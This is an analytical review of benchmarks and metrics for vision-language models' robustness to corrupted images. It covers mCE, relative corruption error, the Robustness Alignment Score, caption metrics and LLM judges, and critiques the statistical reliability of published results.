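Sui and colleagues tested 13 open models on Bench-C. Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, had the highest clean accuracy, 0.667, and lost 0.115 under corruption. Falcon2, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2024, started at 0.441 and lost 0.040. The rest of this table follows by arithmetic:

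| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL | Falcon2 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 66.7% | 44.1% | Qwen2.5-VL |
| Accuracy drop | 11.5 points | 4.0 points | Falcon2 |
| Accuracy retained | 83% | 91% | Falcon2 |
| Corrupted accuracy | 55.2% | 40.1% | Qwen2.5-VL |
| Errors on corrupted images, relative to Falcon2 | 75% | 100% | Qwen2.5-VL |

Falcon2 had the smallest drop of the 13 models and Qwen2.5-VL the largest. But Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on corrupted images was still about 15 percentage points higher than Falcon2's, and none of the other models did better. Qwen2.5-VL is therefore the better choice of the two for bad photographs.

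Sui and colleagues observe that models with higher clean accuracy tend to be more fragile. They suggest that the better models rely on fine visual detail, which blur destroys, while the weaker ones rely on coarse features that survive. Part of the pattern may simply be that a model with more right answers can lose more of them. If every question had four options, guessing would score 25%, and Falcon2 would have only 19 points above chance to lose. On that assumption, Falcon2 keeps 79% of its above-chance accuracy and Qwen2.5-VL keeps 72%, so Qwen2.5-VL still seems to lose a somewhat larger share, though the difference is smaller than their drops suggest.

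Corruption barely changes the models' accuracy ranking. When the 13 models are ranked by corrupted instead of clean accuracy, only SAIL-VL-1.6 and Falcon2 move up, by two places and one place respectively.

### Mean corruption error

The mean corruption error, or mCE, compares a model with a reference model. Let $E_{c,s}$ be the share of wrong answers under corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. Then

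$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s E^{\text{model}}_{c,s}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

The reference model always scores 100%, and lower is better. Dividing by the reference model's error within each corruption type keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. If every model gets about 40% of questions wrong under one type, each model's ratio for that type is near 1.

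Saxena and colleagues used the model with the lowest clean accuracy as the reference, as Hendrycks and Dietterich had done with AlexNet. The reference was Gemma 3 12B on MMBench and Molmo2 8B on MMMU-Pro. They averaged over all 49 distortions, so a mirror flip, which has one setting, counts as much as Gaussian noise, which has three.

A model's errors on corrupted images include the questions it would have got wrong anyway, so mCE depends heavily on clean accuracy. Qwen3-VL 30B, for example, gets 9.3% of MMBench questions wrong on clean images and Gemma gets 14.7% wrong, a ratio of 63%. Qwen's mCE is almost the same, at 62.9%. For six of the eight models compared with Gemma, mCE is within five points of the ratio of clean errors. The largest exception is InternVL3.5 8B, with a ratio of 74% and an mCE of 81%. It ranks third by clean accuracy and sixth by mCE. Clean accuracy alone therefore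 predicts most of the mCE ranking on MMBench.

mCE is still useful, since users want low error on corrupted images. But it measures nearly the same thing as corrupted accuracy, and it shouldn't be read as evidence that a model resists corruption.

### Visual gain and relative corruption error

Relative corruption error, RCE, compares the loss under corruption with the loss when the image is missing altogether. Saxena and colleagues define it for each corruption setting:

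$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{corrupted accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy without the image}} \times 100\%$$

RCE divides the accuracy lost to corruption by the visual gain, which is the accuracy a model gains from seeing the image. An RCE of 0% means the corruption does no harm, 100% means the model does as badly as it would without an image, and anything above 100% means it would do better without one. On MMBench, the strongest upsampling had an average RCE of 65.6%, so it removed about two thirds of the accuracy gained from the images.

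RCE makes losses comparable between benchmarks that depend on images to different degrees, but it can also make a model look less robust because it guesses well without images. On MMMU-Pro, the strongest upsampling lowered the accuracy of both Molmo2 models by 5.6 points. The 4-billion-parameter version has a visual gain of 12.0 points, so its RCE is 47%. The 8-billion-parameter version has almost the same clean accuracy but scores four points higher without images, so its visual gain is only 7.4 points and its RCE is 76%.

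RCE and mCE can disagree sharply, as they do for these five of the nine models on MMMU-Pro:

| Model | mCE | Rank by mCE | Mean RCE | Rank by mean RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 14B | 85.0% | 1 | 5.2% | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 89.0% | 2 | 12.1% | 7 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 89.1% | 3 | 16.5% | 8 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 98.9% | 6 | −6.8% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 101.1% | 9 | 24.2% | 9 |

Qwen3-VL 4B ranks best by RCE even though it answers fewer than a third of the clean questions correctly. Saxena and colleagues explain disagreements between RCE and mCE by noting that mCE compares error rates across models, whereas RCE compares each model with itself. They add that models with high visual gain but moderate accuracy, such as InternVL3.5, do better on RCE and worse on mCE. Their MMBench results don't support this, because the three InternVL3.5 models have higher mCE than the Qwen3-VL models and also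 higher mean RCE (6.0% to 7.7%, against 3.5% to 5.2%).

Both measures average over all settings, which can hide a few very large drops. Saxena and colleagues therefore also report the worst-case drop, the largest across their 133 settings, and the severe-failure rate, the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. On a hard test, a tenth is only a few points. Gemma 3 starts at 33.0% on MMMU-Pro, so a drop of more than 3.3 points counts as severe. Its severe-failure rate is 27.1%, but it never loses more than ten points, which the paper elsewhere uses as the threshold for a catastrophic drop.

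### What a few hundred questions can show

The negative RCE of Qwen3-VL 4B would mean that distorting the images helped. Since visual gain is a fixed number for each model, the mean RCE is the mean drop divided by the gain, and one can work backwards. The gain is 7.1 points, so

$$-0.068 \times 7.1 \approx -0.48 \text{ points}$$

The model scored half a percentage point higher on distorted images than on clean ones. Saxena and colleagues report using 532 MMMU-Pro questions, so the difference is two or three questions.

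The number of scored questions may have been even smaller. The model's reported clean accuracy is 31.5%, which no whole number of right answers out of 532 produces. All nine clean accuracies are consistent with a total of 324 questions, and the drops listed for individual models rise in steps of about 0.31 points, which is one question in 324. If 324 is the correct total, the improvement is between one and two questions.

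Saxena and colleagues conclude from this result that the model hardly relies on the image in reasoning tasks. The visual gain of 7.1 points is fair evidence for that. The negative RCE adds little evidence, even though 74.4% of the settings beat the clean score, because all 133 drops are measured against the same clean run. If the model happened to miss two borderline questions on the clean images but got them right on most of the distorted ones, nearly every setting would look like an improvement.

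The uncertainty in a paired drop depends on the number of answers that change. For $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

and the true drop should lie within about two standard errors of the measured one. For Qwen3-VL 4B on MMMU-Pro, distortion on average turned 2.4% of answers from right to wrong and about 2.8% from wrong to right. With 324 questions, a typical single setting therefore has a margin of about 2.5 points either way, and with 532 about 1.9. Averaging over 133 settings narrows the margin less than one might hope, because the settings share their questions as well as their clean run. To separate a half-point difference from zero in one setting would take about 8,000 questions, three times the size of the full set from which Saxena and colleagues drew their sample.

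RCE is less stable than the drop itself when its denominator, the visual gain, is small. Saxena and colleagues note that every model had a visual gain above 7 points, so RCE can always be computed. But if, for illustration, removing the images changed whether Qwen3-VL 4B was right on a fifth of 324 questions, the margin of error on its visual gain would be almost 5 points. The true gain could then be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points, and the same drop could give RCEs that differ several-fold. The paper also classes two distortions as truly adversarial because this model's RCE exceeded 100%. In both cases, the drop was 7.4 points and the gain was 7.1, a difference of one question in 324.

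Large effects don't have this problem. The strongest upsampling lowered Qwen3-VL 8B's score on the 869 MMBench questions by 30.2 points, with a margin of error of a little over 3 points. A JPEG loss of about 0.3 points has a margin of about one point, so the true loss could be zero.

Saxena and colleagues fixed all random seeds and argue that irregularities in their results therefore reflect the models and not sampling variance. Fixed seeds make a run repeatable, but they don't show whether the results would hold on a different fifth of the benchmark, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

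The term "flip rate" can be ambiguous. Saxena and colleagues define it as the fraction of questions answered correctly on clean images that become incorrect under corruption. For Qwen3-VL 8B under the strongest upsampling, they report 36.3% in one table and 32.4% in another. The model's clean accuracy is 90.2%, so most of the difference would disappear if the higher figure were a share of the questions it answered correctly on clean images and the lower one a share of all questions.

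### How Bench-C chooses its questions

The 4,000 candidate questions for Bench-C, about 200 per task type, cover charts and documents, spatial puzzles made of LEGO bricks, high-resolution street scenes and general knowledge. Sui and colleagues used three small models as selectors (MoonDream2 and the one-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3 and Ovis2), then tested 13 other models.

For each corruption type, a selector answers a question at five severities. Sui and colleagues measure how much its answers vary with a normalised Gini impurity. If $\pi_k$ is the share of the five answers that went to option $k$, out of $K$ options, then

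$$\mathrm{Gini} = \frac{1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2}{1 - 1/K}$$

Suppose a four-option question gets the answers A, A, A, B and C as a blur grows stronger. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, their squares add up to 0.44, and the impurity is $0.56/0.75 \approx 0.75$. Five identical answers give 0, and an even spread over all options would give 1. The question's sensitivity, $\kappa$, is the average impurity over the 19 corruption types and the selectors.

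As written, this formula compares only the answers to the five corrupted versions with each other, ignoring the answer key and the answer to the clean image. If the mildest blur makes the selector choose a wrong option and it keeps that option at every level, the question scores 0 for blur, the same as a question that the selector always gets right. A question on which the selector is guessing will score high. Sensitivity in this sense reflects how much the answers vary across corruption levels more than how much corruption reduces accuracy.

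From the 1,750 questions left after the first cut, Sui and colleagues repeatedly picked the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and variety. Variety is the distance between a question and the average of those already chosen, computed from image and text vectors. The two terms have equal weight, but sensitivity runs from 0 to 1, while variety could in principle run from 0 to 4. The 849 questions with above-average scores became Bench-C, which has 80,655 corrupted images.

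Sui and colleagues also weight each question by $\kappa$ when averaging a model's scores, so the most sensitive of the 849 questions count the most.

Averaged over the 13 models, corruption turned 12.04% of answers from right to wrong and 4.82% from wrong to right, for an average accuracy drop of 7.2 points. Given the average clean accuracy, about 40% of answers were right both times and 43% wrong both times. The models therefore lost nearly a quarter of the answers they had right on clean images. Accuracy retained is 86%, a loss of only a seventh, because it also counts the answers that went from wrong to right.

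Some of the 28 accuracy gains that Sui and colleagues found at the mildest severity must be luck. The largest was Falcon2's gain of 1.3 points under the brightness change, where 40 answers went from wrong to right and 29 from right to wrong. If each of those changes had been a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five.

### The Robustness Alignment Score

Accuracy ignores confidence. A model can keep the right answer and become less sure of it, or switch to a wrong one and become more sure. Sui and colleagues propose the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) to capture these changes, using the probabilities $p_k$ that the model assigns to the options. It combines two quantities. Uncertainty is the normalised entropy of the probabilities, which is 0 when the model puts everything on one option and 1 when it is evenly split:

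$$S = \frac{-\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log K}$$

Calibration error is the distance between the model's confidence, which is its highest probability, and the result:

$$C = \big|\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer is right}] - \max_k p_k\,\big|$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $\Delta S$ and $\Delta C$ be the changes from the clean image to the corrupted one, and let $[x]_+$ be $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

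$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

The score runs from −2 to 1, and higher is better. The second term adds a penalty when the model becomes more certain but less well calibrated, and the third adds one when the model becomes better calibrated but less certain.

To see how it works on one question, take an invented case with four options. On the clean image, the model gives the right option a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.10, so $S = 0.68$ and $C = 0.30$. Here are three things that could happen when the image is corrupted, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other options:

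| Answer on the corrupted image | Confidence | $\Delta C$ | $\Delta S$ | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and confident | 0.85 | +0.55 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| Wrong and unsure | 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.28 | −0.10 |
| Still right but unsure | 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.28 | −0.30 |

In the first row, the calibration error rises from 0.30 to 0.85 and uncertainty falls, so the overconfidence penalty applies: $-0.55 - 0.55 \times 0.25 \approx -0.69$. The two wrong answers lower accuracy equally, but the confident one gets a much lower RAS, which is sensible because a user has no warning of a confident mistake.

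The last two rows are harder to defend, because the model that kept the right answer scores worse than the one that lost it. This happens whenever confidence is below 0.5. At a confidence of 0.40, for example, a wrong answer is 0.40 away from its result (0), while a right answer is 0.60 away from its result (1). With four options, confidence can go as low as 0.25. The effect should matter little for models whose confidence is nearly always high, such as Gemma 3, whose clean uncertainty averages 0.08, but it could matter for Falcon2, whose average is 0.51.

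Ranking the 13 models by RAS instead of accuracy drop changes their order very little. Sui and colleagues describe the two measures as not highly consistent, pointing out that Falcon2 beats mPLUG-Owl3 on accuracy drop but loses to it on RAS. Those two models swap first and third place, but no model moves by more than two places, and the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.96. Qwen2.5-VL comes last on both.

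Sui and colleagues also found that, after standardisation, RAS changes more than accuracy does from one severity to the next for every model. One would expect this of any continuous score, because confidence can shift slightly without changing whether the answer is right. It doesn't show that the extra movement reflects anything a user would notice. RAS is probably more useful for diagnosing a model than for ranking several. It needs the probability of every option, so it can't be computed for closed models whose interfaces return only text.

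Sui and colleagues split the questions by whether the model answered them correctly on clean images. They call RAS on the correctly answered questions destructive robustness, and RAS on the rest corrective robustness. Idefics3 had weak destructive robustness but positive corrective robustness scores under every corruption. They attribute this to instability, with corruption easily flipping the model's answers from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The RAS formula may also account for some of this pattern. Idefics3 is very confident on clean images, so when it is wrong, its calibration error is already near the maximum and can hardly get worse.

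### Whether choosing sensitive questions exaggerates fragility

Sui and colleagues partly answer the objection that Bench-C overstates fragility. They write that they did not deliberately favour difficult questions, but wanted a more balanced mix in which questions insensitive to corruption no longer hide the differences between models. They describe the benchmark as a stress test.

If corruption had no effect on the 3,151 excluded questions, the average drop of 7.2 points would shrink to roughly 1.5 points over the full 4,000. The real figure could be higher, because about 900 of the excluded questions had shown some sensitivity, or lower, because the 7.2-point average gives extra weight to the most sensitive questions. Multiplying mean RCE by visual gain in Saxena and colleagues' results gives average drops of 1.7 to 3.5 points on ordinary MMBench questions. They used different models,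 distortions and distortion strengths, so the agreement is only approximate. Still, the drops on Bench-C are probably several times larger than they would be on an unselected test.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, and Bench-C's selection of questions helps with them. When most questions get the same answer from every model under every corruption, the differences between models are too small to measure with a few hundred questions, so Bench-C uses 849 questions whose answers change. This excludes questions that models can answer from the text, which is no loss. But it also excludes questions about objects large and clear enough to survive a heavy blur, and a model that gets these right is robust in the ordinary sense. RCE keeps both kinds and corrects for the text-only answers by subtracting accuracy without the image. For estimating how often bad pictures will cause errors,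 RCE or the plain drop in accuracy on an unselected set is the better guide, provided the set is large enough.

Sui and colleagues name three other limits. Their corruptions are mostly synthetic and may not fully represent real degradations. Their questions are all multiple choice, so they don't test open-ended reasoning or text generation. RAS uses only the option probabilities, so it doesn't measure how the model combines the image with the words.

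## Scoring captions and free-text answers

An open question can have many right answers, and the tester must decide which wordings to accept. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) gives an example. A Claude model had to say where someone took a photograph of the Togetsukyo Bridge in Kyoto, as defocus blur increased:

| Blur severity | Place named in the answer | Confidence the model stated |
|---|---|---|
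| 0 (clean) | Togetsukyo Bridge, Arashiyama, Kyoto | 90% |
| 1 | Kyoto | 80% |
| 2 | Kyoto | 75% |
| 3 | Kyoto | 70% |
| 4 | Lake Como, Italy | 75% |
| 5 | a lake | 60% |

Exact matching gives credit only when the answer and the answer key are the same string. The key here lists the country, city, district and two names for the bridge, so all six answers would fail, and the score would not change at severity 4, where the model went from right to wrong.

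Better rules prevent most scoring errors on short answers. The scorer in *ASTERISM* (2026) accepts listed aliases, allows a tolerance on numbers where the original task did, takes the last explicit answer in a long response and rejects hedged answers that name several options. An annotator who could not see its decisions agreed with it on 599 of 600 outputs from a model that reasons at length before answering. Nobody can list every acceptable caption, so for longer text testers count the words shared with a reference, compare its vector with the reference's or have a language model grade it.

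### Word overlap

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of a caption's word sequences also occur in a human-written reference:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}\text{-}N = \min\!\big(1,\, e^{\,1 - r/c}\big)\cdot \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n\Big)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the caption's $n$-word sequences that the reference also contains, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the caption and the reference. The first factor penalises captions shorter than the reference.

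The Kyoto answers show how this goes wrong. The reference here is the model's 32-word answer to the clean photograph, and stated confidences are left out. At severity 1 the answer is just "Kyoto, Japan". Both words occur in the reference, but the length penalty is $e^{1-32/2}$, so BLEU-1 is practically zero. The Lake Como answer has 26 words, 13 of which occur in the reference, mostly words like "the", "this", "photo" and "taken". Its BLEU-1 is 0.40, so the wrong answer scores higher than the correct one.

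CIDEr, a metric designed for captions, reduces the influence of such filler words. It represents each caption as a list of weights $g_n$, one for each $n$-word sequence, and the weight is higher for sequences that are rare across the dataset's reference captions. The score is the average cosine similarity with the $m$ references, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction and 0 that they share nothing:

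$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g_n(\text{caption}),\, g_n(\text{reference}_j)\big)$$

CIDEr gives "Kyoto" far more weight than "the", but still treats "pavement" and "sidewalk" as unrelated. Its final score is an average over sequences of one to four words. *R-Bench* avoids BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE because they tend to penalise errors more than they reward correct content, so a more complete caption can get a lower score.

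Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, compared word-overlap metrics with Sentence-BERT, a network that maps sentences with similar meanings to similar vectors. They tested eight models on clean images from the captioning datasets Flickr30k and NoCaps, and on distorted versions of 1,000 Flickr30k images.

The metrics ranked models differently even on clean images. On Flickr30k, SmolVLM ranked first by CIDEr but sixth by both BLEU-1 and Sentence-BERT similarity. The best score on each metric was higher on NoCaps, which Velayuthan and Tavakkoli attribute to its more descriptive reference captions. NoCaps also has about eleven references per image, compared with five in Flickr30k, which gives a caption more chances to match.

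Under distortion, the size of the loss depends on the metric. These are the scores for BLIP, an older captioning model, on clean Flickr30k images and under medium Gaussian blur, assuming that both of their tables refer to the same version of BLIP:

| Metric | Clean | Medium Gaussian blur | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.614 | 0.250 | 41% |
| CIDEr | 0.366 | 0.008 | 2% |
| Sentence-BERT similarity | 0.582 | 0.251 | 43% |

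The captions lost almost all of their CIDEr score. BLEU-1 fell less because a caption that has become vague or wrong still contains common words.

Velayuthan and Tavakkoli conclude that many current models stay robust under mild noise and degrade under heavy distortion. Their scores for distorted images don't establish this, because each combination of distortion and strength has a score for only one model, and the model changes from row to row. Gaussian noise seems to do less harm at high strength (0.471 similarity) than at low strength (0.431), but the first score is for BLIP-2 and the second is for SmolVLM. They also name motion blur as one of the most damaging distortions, yet SmolVLM2 scored 0.362 under strong motion blur, while a LLaVA model scored 0.239 under strong defocus blur.

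### Embedding similarity and MMCBench

MMCBench replaces reference captions with vectors. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to describe a corrupted image in as much detail as possible. They then used CLIP, which maps images and text into the same vector space, to measure how well the description matched the original clean image. For 1,000 images $x_i$ and 29 corruptions $c$, the score is

$$S = \frac{100}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\sum_{c=1}^{29}\cos\Big(\mathrm{CLIP}(x_i),\ \mathrm{CLIP}\big(\text{caption of } c(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

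The theoretical maximum is 2,900, which would require a cosine similarity of 1 for every caption. Each model has four scores, one for heavy and one for light corruption on each of two image sets, "hard" and "random", and the ranking uses their average.

Zhang and colleagues chose the hard images by having three small captioners (ViT-GPT2, BLIP Base and GIT Base) describe 3 million images, both clean and under the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3. They kept the 1,000 images whose descriptions changed most. This selection puts the same three captioners at a disadvantage in the ranking. Under heavy corruption, they scored 146 to 177 points lower on hard images than on random ones, compared with 26 points for CogVLM, the overall leader. Comparisons between older captioners and newer models are therefore fairer on the random images.

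These are five of the 38 models in the ranking, all from 2023 or earlier:

| Model | Hard, heavy | Hard, light | Random, heavy | Random, light | Average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 815 | 887 | 841 | 886 | 857.25 | 1 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 7B) | 760 | 856 | 799 | 848 | 815.75 | 2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 631 | 803 | 738 | 844 | 754.00 | 18 (tied) |
| ViT-GPT2 | 357 | 399 | 503 | 551 | 452.50 | 37 |
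| MiniGPT-v2 | 375 | 426 | 468 | 498 | 441.75 | 38 |

CogVLM averages a cosine of about 0.30 per corruption, and MiniGPT-v2 averages 0.15. Even for a good caption, the cosine between CLIP's image and text vectors is well below 1, so 2,900 is not a realistic maximum and CogVLM's score is not 30% of perfect. The usable range is narrow, with second and fourteenth place 46 points apart, or 0.016 per corruption.

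Each model's score on clean images would be a better reference point, but the ranking doesn't include it. A low score can therefore mean that corruption did a lot of damage or that the model writes poor captions anyway. Comparing a model's results under light and heavy corruption partly distinguishes the two. Qwen-VL-Chat ranks fourth on lightly corrupted random images and 22nd on heavily corrupted hard ones, a drop that isn't visible in its average.

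CLIP similarity also misses small errors that matter. If blur makes a model describe the number 47 bus as number 41, the caption still describes a red bus on a street, so its vector should hardly change. The CLIP version that Zhang and colleagues used takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so the number may be unreadable even in the clean photograph.

Zhang and colleagues call their approach self-consistency, a name that better fits a second score they report. This score uses only CLIP's text encoder to compare a model's caption of each corrupted image with its caption of the clean image. R-Bench objects to similarity measures because a model can be consistently wrong. That objection applies to the second score but not to the main one, because a caption that is wrong about the clean image matches that image poorly.

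Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give an example from the part of MMCBench that tests image generators. Lafite ranks first of 27 when they compare its images with one another, but 26th when they compare the images with the prompts.

ViT-GPT2's captions for lightly corrupted random images agree with its captions for the clean versions slightly better than CogVLM's do (0.75 against 0.73 per corruption), but they match the images much less well (0.19 against 0.31). CogVLM ranks first on matching the images but 21st on agreement between its captions for clean and corrupted images. One likely reason is that detailed captions contain more that can change, so the agreement score favours short, generic ones.

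### When a model declines to answer

MiniGPT-v2, which tended not to caption corrupted images, came last on both scores. Half of the 38 models scored above 800 on lightly corrupted random images, so those images must still have shown enough to describe. MiniGPT-v2 scored 498, the lowest. If refusals explain that score, most of them were failures, because other models could describe the images. Refusing may be more reasonable when images are heavily corrupted, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the model refused at each corruption strength.

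Answering despite the corruption can be worse than declining to answer. In the Kyoto example, the model named the wrong country at severity 4 with more confidence than it had in the right city at severity 3. In the same paper, GPT-4V replied to a noisy picture of sheep that the distortion made details hard to discern. That reply would score near zero on word overlap, and lower on embedding similarity than a vivid but invented description of a field.

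Models can decline selectively if the prompt allows it. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) let models reject ambiguous images in a classification task with ImageNet-C corruptions, and they classified the remaining images with nearly perfect accuracy. Captions also became more varied as corruption increased, which could warn a tester that a model is guessing. But a model can reach high accuracy by rejecting most images, so accuracy has to be reported with the share of images answered.

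The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher, as an invented example shows. Model A captions 100 corrupted images and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B declines 50 of the 100 and gets 48 right and 2 wrong. A wins by 60 to 48 if declining counts as failure, but B wins by 96% to 60% if declined images are excluded. If declining scores zero and each wrong answer loses $k$ points, the scores are $60 - 40k$ and $48 - 2k$, so B wins when $k$ is more than about 0.32. B is therefore the better model even if a wrong answer does only a third as much harm as a right answer does good.

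The fairest rule would count declining as right only when a careful person could not answer either, but that again means checking corrupted images by hand. Reporting refusals separately takes less work, and *Seeing without Looking* (2026) does this with an "unknown rate" beside accuracy. This rate doesn't catch every case of missing evidence. With the image removed, a LLaVA model in that paper answered "no" to all 300 yes-or-no questions, so its unknown rate was zero and its accuracy was 50%.

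### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that grades a free-text answer, usually against a reference answer. A typical prompt, printed in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), contains the question, the reference and the model's answer, with instructions to accept equivalent wording and ignore style.

R-Bench uses a text-only GPT model as a judge. In multiple choice, the judge is used only when the response is not a plain option letter. For short answers of under ten words, it compares the response directly with the reference. For captions of around 40 words, it checks how well the response covers each point in the reference. Its score reflects completeness, precision and relevance. The judge grades every answer five times, and the final score is a weighted average between 0 and 1.

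Repetition averages out the judge's random variation, but it can't correct a consistent bias. The appendix to R-Bench acknowledges that, because the benchmark depends on a GPT judge, it is suitable for comparing models but not for scoring individual images. Five people took the same test, and their average caption score was 0.425 after R-Bench dropped the highest and lowest scorers. GPT-4o scored 0.414, so a caption score near 0.4 is about what a competent person gets. Relative robustness is lower still because it multiplies two such scores. A caption that scores 0.45 on the clean image and keeps 60% of its content under corruption gets 0.27.

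A judge that cannot see the image also can't check details missing from the reference. If a model captioning a blurred street scene mentions a dog that isn't in the reference, the judge can't tell whether the model invented the dog or the reference left it out. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) withholds the images so that the judge doesn't repeat the visual task, and provides grading criteria that the judge can check against the reference alone.

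Model judges agree with people fairly well when they have a reference answer. In *MemEye* (2026), GPT-5.2 and a human annotator made the same accept-or-reject decision on 69 of 71 answers. Both disagreements concerned one question about a route, which the reference described by appearance and the model by landmarks. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) found a correlation of 0.82 between a GPT-5-mini judge and four annotators on 250 responses, and traced most discrepancies to superficial keyword matching or leniency. Agreement is lower when the grading is finer. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), Qwen2.5 judges rated how closely five answers to the same question agreed in meaning. Their ratings matched the annotators' exactly for 66% of the sets of answers and were within one point for 91%.

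Judges do much worse when they see the image but have no reference answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 multimodal models a question, an image and a candidate answer. The judges rejected only 42.4% of the wrong answers, and 29.7% when the answer came with a plausible explanation. The Lake Como answer has such an explanation, citing mountains and water, and a judge looking at the blurred photograph might well accept it. Cai and colleagues repeated the test with nine of the judges on images with JPEG compression or Gaussian noise. Explanations cut the rejection of wrong answers by 18 to 19 points, compared with 16 points for the same judges on clean images.

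For corruption tests, the damage follows from a short calculation. Let $h$ be the share of right answers that a judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. If corruption changes neither share, then

$$\text{measured drop} = (h - f) \times \text{true drop}$$

For a true accuracy drop of 20 points, the published acceptance rates give:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Measured drop |
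|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with a reference (*MemEye*) | 98% | 3% | 18.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no reference, answers with explanations (Cai and colleagues) | 89% | 32% | 11.4 points |
| Average of 14 judges, same conditions (Cai and colleagues) | 87% | 70% | 3.4 points |

Cai and colleagues chose difficult questions, so the last two rows probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions. A lenient judge can still make a model look more robust than it is.

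Graded scales can also understate a loss of quality. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, compared three multimodal judges with human ratings from 1 to 5 and found exact agreement on only 32–34% of answers. All three judges overrated the worst answers and underrated the best. A drop from 5 to 1 in human ratings would appear as a drop of 2.2 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.5 with LLaVA-Critic and 1.0 with Phi-4.

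Some of the disagreement comes from having a single annotator score each answer. On Polaris, a captioning set that averages ratings from at least three annotators per caption, LLaVA-Critic matched the human rating 80.9% of the time, and its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.91. But Phi-4, a model twice its size, reached a correlation of only 0.13 on Polaris. A judge's size and its record on other tasks are therefore poor guides to how well it grades captions, so a tester needs to check it against human ratings of the captions being scored, including captions of corrupted images.

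## Whether stronger distortion makes questions harder

Corruption benchmarks rely on the assumption that a higher severity setting makes a question harder. Otherwise, it makes little sense to average a model's errors over five severities, or to fit a slope through them as Ishmam and colleagues do. Whether the assumption holds depends on whether "severity" means the number the tester gives the program, how bad the picture looks to a person, or how many more questions the model gets wrong.

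How severe a distortion looks to a person can differ widely from how much it lowers a model's score. The strongest darkening in VLM-RobustBench has a brightness factor of 0.1. If the program multiplies every pixel value by that factor, white becomes a very dark grey and a person sees an almost black picture. But about 26 of 256 brightness levels remain, and every outline stays where it was. Saxena and colleagues found that this darkening lowered their models' MMBench scores by only 1.6 points, while the mildest glass blur, which a person might barely notice, lowered them by 8.1. They call this the severity paradox.

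The paper gives a second figure for the drop in accuracy from darkening, an average of 3.99 points for the three Qwen3-VL models. That figure can't be right if the paper's other counts are correct, because by those counts darkening turned only about 3.1% of the models' answers from right to wrong, and accuracy can't fall by more than that.

### Forty-two corruptions at three levels

Saxena and colleagues ran 135 tests for each model on each benchmark: the 133 distortion settings, one clean run and one run without images. They sampled a fifth of MMBench's 4,329 questions and a fifth of MMMU-Pro's 2,658, keeping the mix of categories. The main results come from nine models that had to reply with just the letter of an option. Two other models reason in text before answering.

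Saxena and colleagues tested 11 models in their March 2026 preprint and 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, in the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The main losses are the same in both versions, at about 8 points for mild glass blur and up to 34 for the worst distortions.

These are the MMBench losses in the preprint, averaged over the three Qwen3-VL and three InternVL3.5 models that answered directly:

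| Corruption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 3.1 | 15.3 | 29.6 |
| Elastic transform | 0.8 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Zoom blur | 1.1 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| Solarisation | 6.2 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| Pixelation | 0.4 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| Shot noise | 1.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 |
| Glass blur | 8.4 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Six of the eight rows rise from left to right, though unevenly. Pixelation has almost no effect until its last step, which lowers scores by nearly ten points. The glass blur row falls from left to right, and the solarisation row falls before it rises.

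Averaged over all 42 corruptions and nine models, the loss on MMBench is about 0.7 points at the low level, 1.9 at the middle level and 4.5 at the high level. On MMMU-Pro the losses are about 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7. Of the 378 combinations of model and corruption, two lose more than ten points on MMBench at the low level, nine at the middle level and 38 at the high level. Both cases at the low level are glass blur.

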